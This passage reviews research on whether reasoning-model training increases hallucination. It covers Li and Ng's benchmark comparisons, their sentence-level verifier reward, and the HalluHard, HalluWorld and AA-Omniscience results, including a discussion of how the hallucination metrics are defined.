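Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*) that such training increases hallucination. They compared six pairs of models on TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a similar test in Chinese) and HaluEval, where the model must choose the correct one of two answers. The reasoning model did worse in every pair.

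However, only two of the six pairs include a model that was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B. In the other four, the reasoning model was "distilled", meaning it learned by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs. The table gives scores for three of the six pairs and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested separately. Higher scores are better.

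| Models compared | Training of the second model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 53.0, 45.2 | 70.6, 51.8 | 59.1, 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation of R1 | 36.7, 6.9 | 38.4, 11.6 | 32.0, 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 26.4, 8.8 | 36.7, 14.6 | 12.2, 4.6 |
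| GPT-4o, o1 | Reinforcement learning | 59.0, 62.4 | 62.6, 70.2 | 53.1, 56.0 |

R1 scored substantially lower than V3, but the distilled models lost a much larger share of their starting scores. Their losses fit Schulman's argument about imitation better than an argument about reinforcement learning, since a small model copied the answers of a far larger one that knew more. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests. All of these are finished models that may differ in other ways too, so neither the DeepSeek nor the OpenAI pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

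Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. Random guessing between HaluEval's two answers would be right half the time, yet the distilled 7B model was right 11.6% of the time. Many of its replies probably didn't contain a verdict that the test could parse, in which case part of what Li and Ng count as hallucination is a failure to follow the format. A less likely explanation is that the model systematically chose falsehoods.

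They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. A final-answer reward does not penalise such steps if the answer is right. This supports their diagnosis, but the sample includes only cases where R1 did worse, so it does not show how often R1's reasoning helped.

Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why a 1-or-0 reward might cause hallucination. One is that training is unstable when the model is rarely right. They show that the variance of a training update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This variance is small when p is small, but it is large relative to the square of the average update. That ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%. When p is small, most updates are therefore zero, with an occasional large jump.

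Their second reason is that the model must keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, which makes fabrication more likely. This is in tension with *The Alignment Paradox*, where confident hallucinations rose as the model's probabilities became more concentrated. The third is that a model which always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training gives it no signal to change. This explains why an error could survive training, but not why training would produce more errors. None of the three reasons treats abstention as a separate option, so the simpler argument, that guessing carries no penalty, remains the more direct explanation.

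Their remedy keeps reinforcement learning but changes the reward. An automatic verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score is added to the reward for the final answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in ten sentences, five contradicted and five neutral. It earns 1 for the answer and −0.5 for the reasoning, a total of 0.5. A wrong answer with eight supported sentences and two neutral ones earns 0.8, so a model can earn more for well-supported reasoning than for a right answer reached through false claims. The method also adjusts the training signal for each sentence, so that false steps become less likely even when the final answer is right.

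This training raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% accuracy on school-level maths. It also did better on HaluEval than GRPO trained on the same mixture of questions with only the final-answer reward. The algorithm was nearly the same, so the difference came mostly from what the feedback covered. But an "I don't know" still gets no final-answer reward.

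### Reasoning models that hallucinate less

In tests of newer models, reasoning did not consistently make hallucination worse. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. It hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3.2, going from 75.8% to 76.8%.

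More reasoning did not consistently lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that more effort tends to produce longer answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

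The evidence on abstention is mixed too. Fan and colleagues cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that reasoning made models abstain less, and Song and colleagues, who warned that reinforcement learning can make models less willing to refuse unanswerable questions. In Fan and colleagues' own short test of obscure facts, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on than off, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

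*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference model of a small artificial world. On its hardest grid tasks, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, followed by o3-mini at 17.0% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning at 17.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did about two points better with reasoning than without. Reasoning should help with grid tasks, so these results may not carry over to questions about obscure people.

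Switching reasoning on and off also tests the effect of reasoning before answering, while Li and Ng's claim is about the effect of training a model to reason. A model with its reasoning switched off may still have been through reinforcement learning, and any harm from that training would appear in both settings.

### Error rates of finished models

HalluHard's rates are so high partly because of what they count. Models answer questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, then two follow-up questions in the same conversation, and have to cite a source for each factual claim. For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is

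hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could extract and verify

A claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source is wrong or does not support it, so a true statement with an invented reference is an error. For programming, the rate is the share of answers that contain at least one made-up package, import or function call. The published averages combine this rate with the rate for claims.

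Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On questions about research papers, search reduced Opus 4.5's wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond the content of the source. GPT-5.2 improved similarly on references but still misreported content in 51.6% of claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models could not open many of the papers, which were PDFs.

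The researchers also asked models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. They tended to guess about the real ones, perhaps because they had some trace of the subject in memory and so had some chance of being right. A reward that doesn't penalize wrong guesses would encourage this behaviour, though the test does not show that such a reward caused it.

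The two models with the lowest rates in HalluHard, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had successors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company launched in October 2026, covers more recent ones. It asks factual questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

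This formula measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer, so a model can have a low rate and still make many mistakes. A model that gets 90 questions right and 5 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 40 right and 12 wrong and declines 48 has a rate of only 20%, even though it made more than twice as many errors.

The lowest rate belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, on which 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. If this is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures allow an estimate of how often the models err:

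| Model | Net score | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but is wrong over four times as often, because it seldom abstains when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its 4% reflects frequent abstention as well as caution in the answers it gives.

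When Artificial Analysis introduced the first version of the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. That version had 6,000 automatically generated questions. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so comparing scores from the two versions doesn't directly measure progress.

None of these rates measures the effect of RLHF, because neither benchmark compares the same model before and after preference training. A high rate could come from pretraining, SFT, human feedback or a reward for final answers, and a model with a low rate could still have gone through a training stage that raised it. The models also differ in size, training data, supervised examples, rewards and willingness to decline, and web search alone halved the rate for Opus 4.5. A developer could lower a model's AA-Omniscience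 rate by rewarding refusals, as KnowRL did, without teaching it any new facts.
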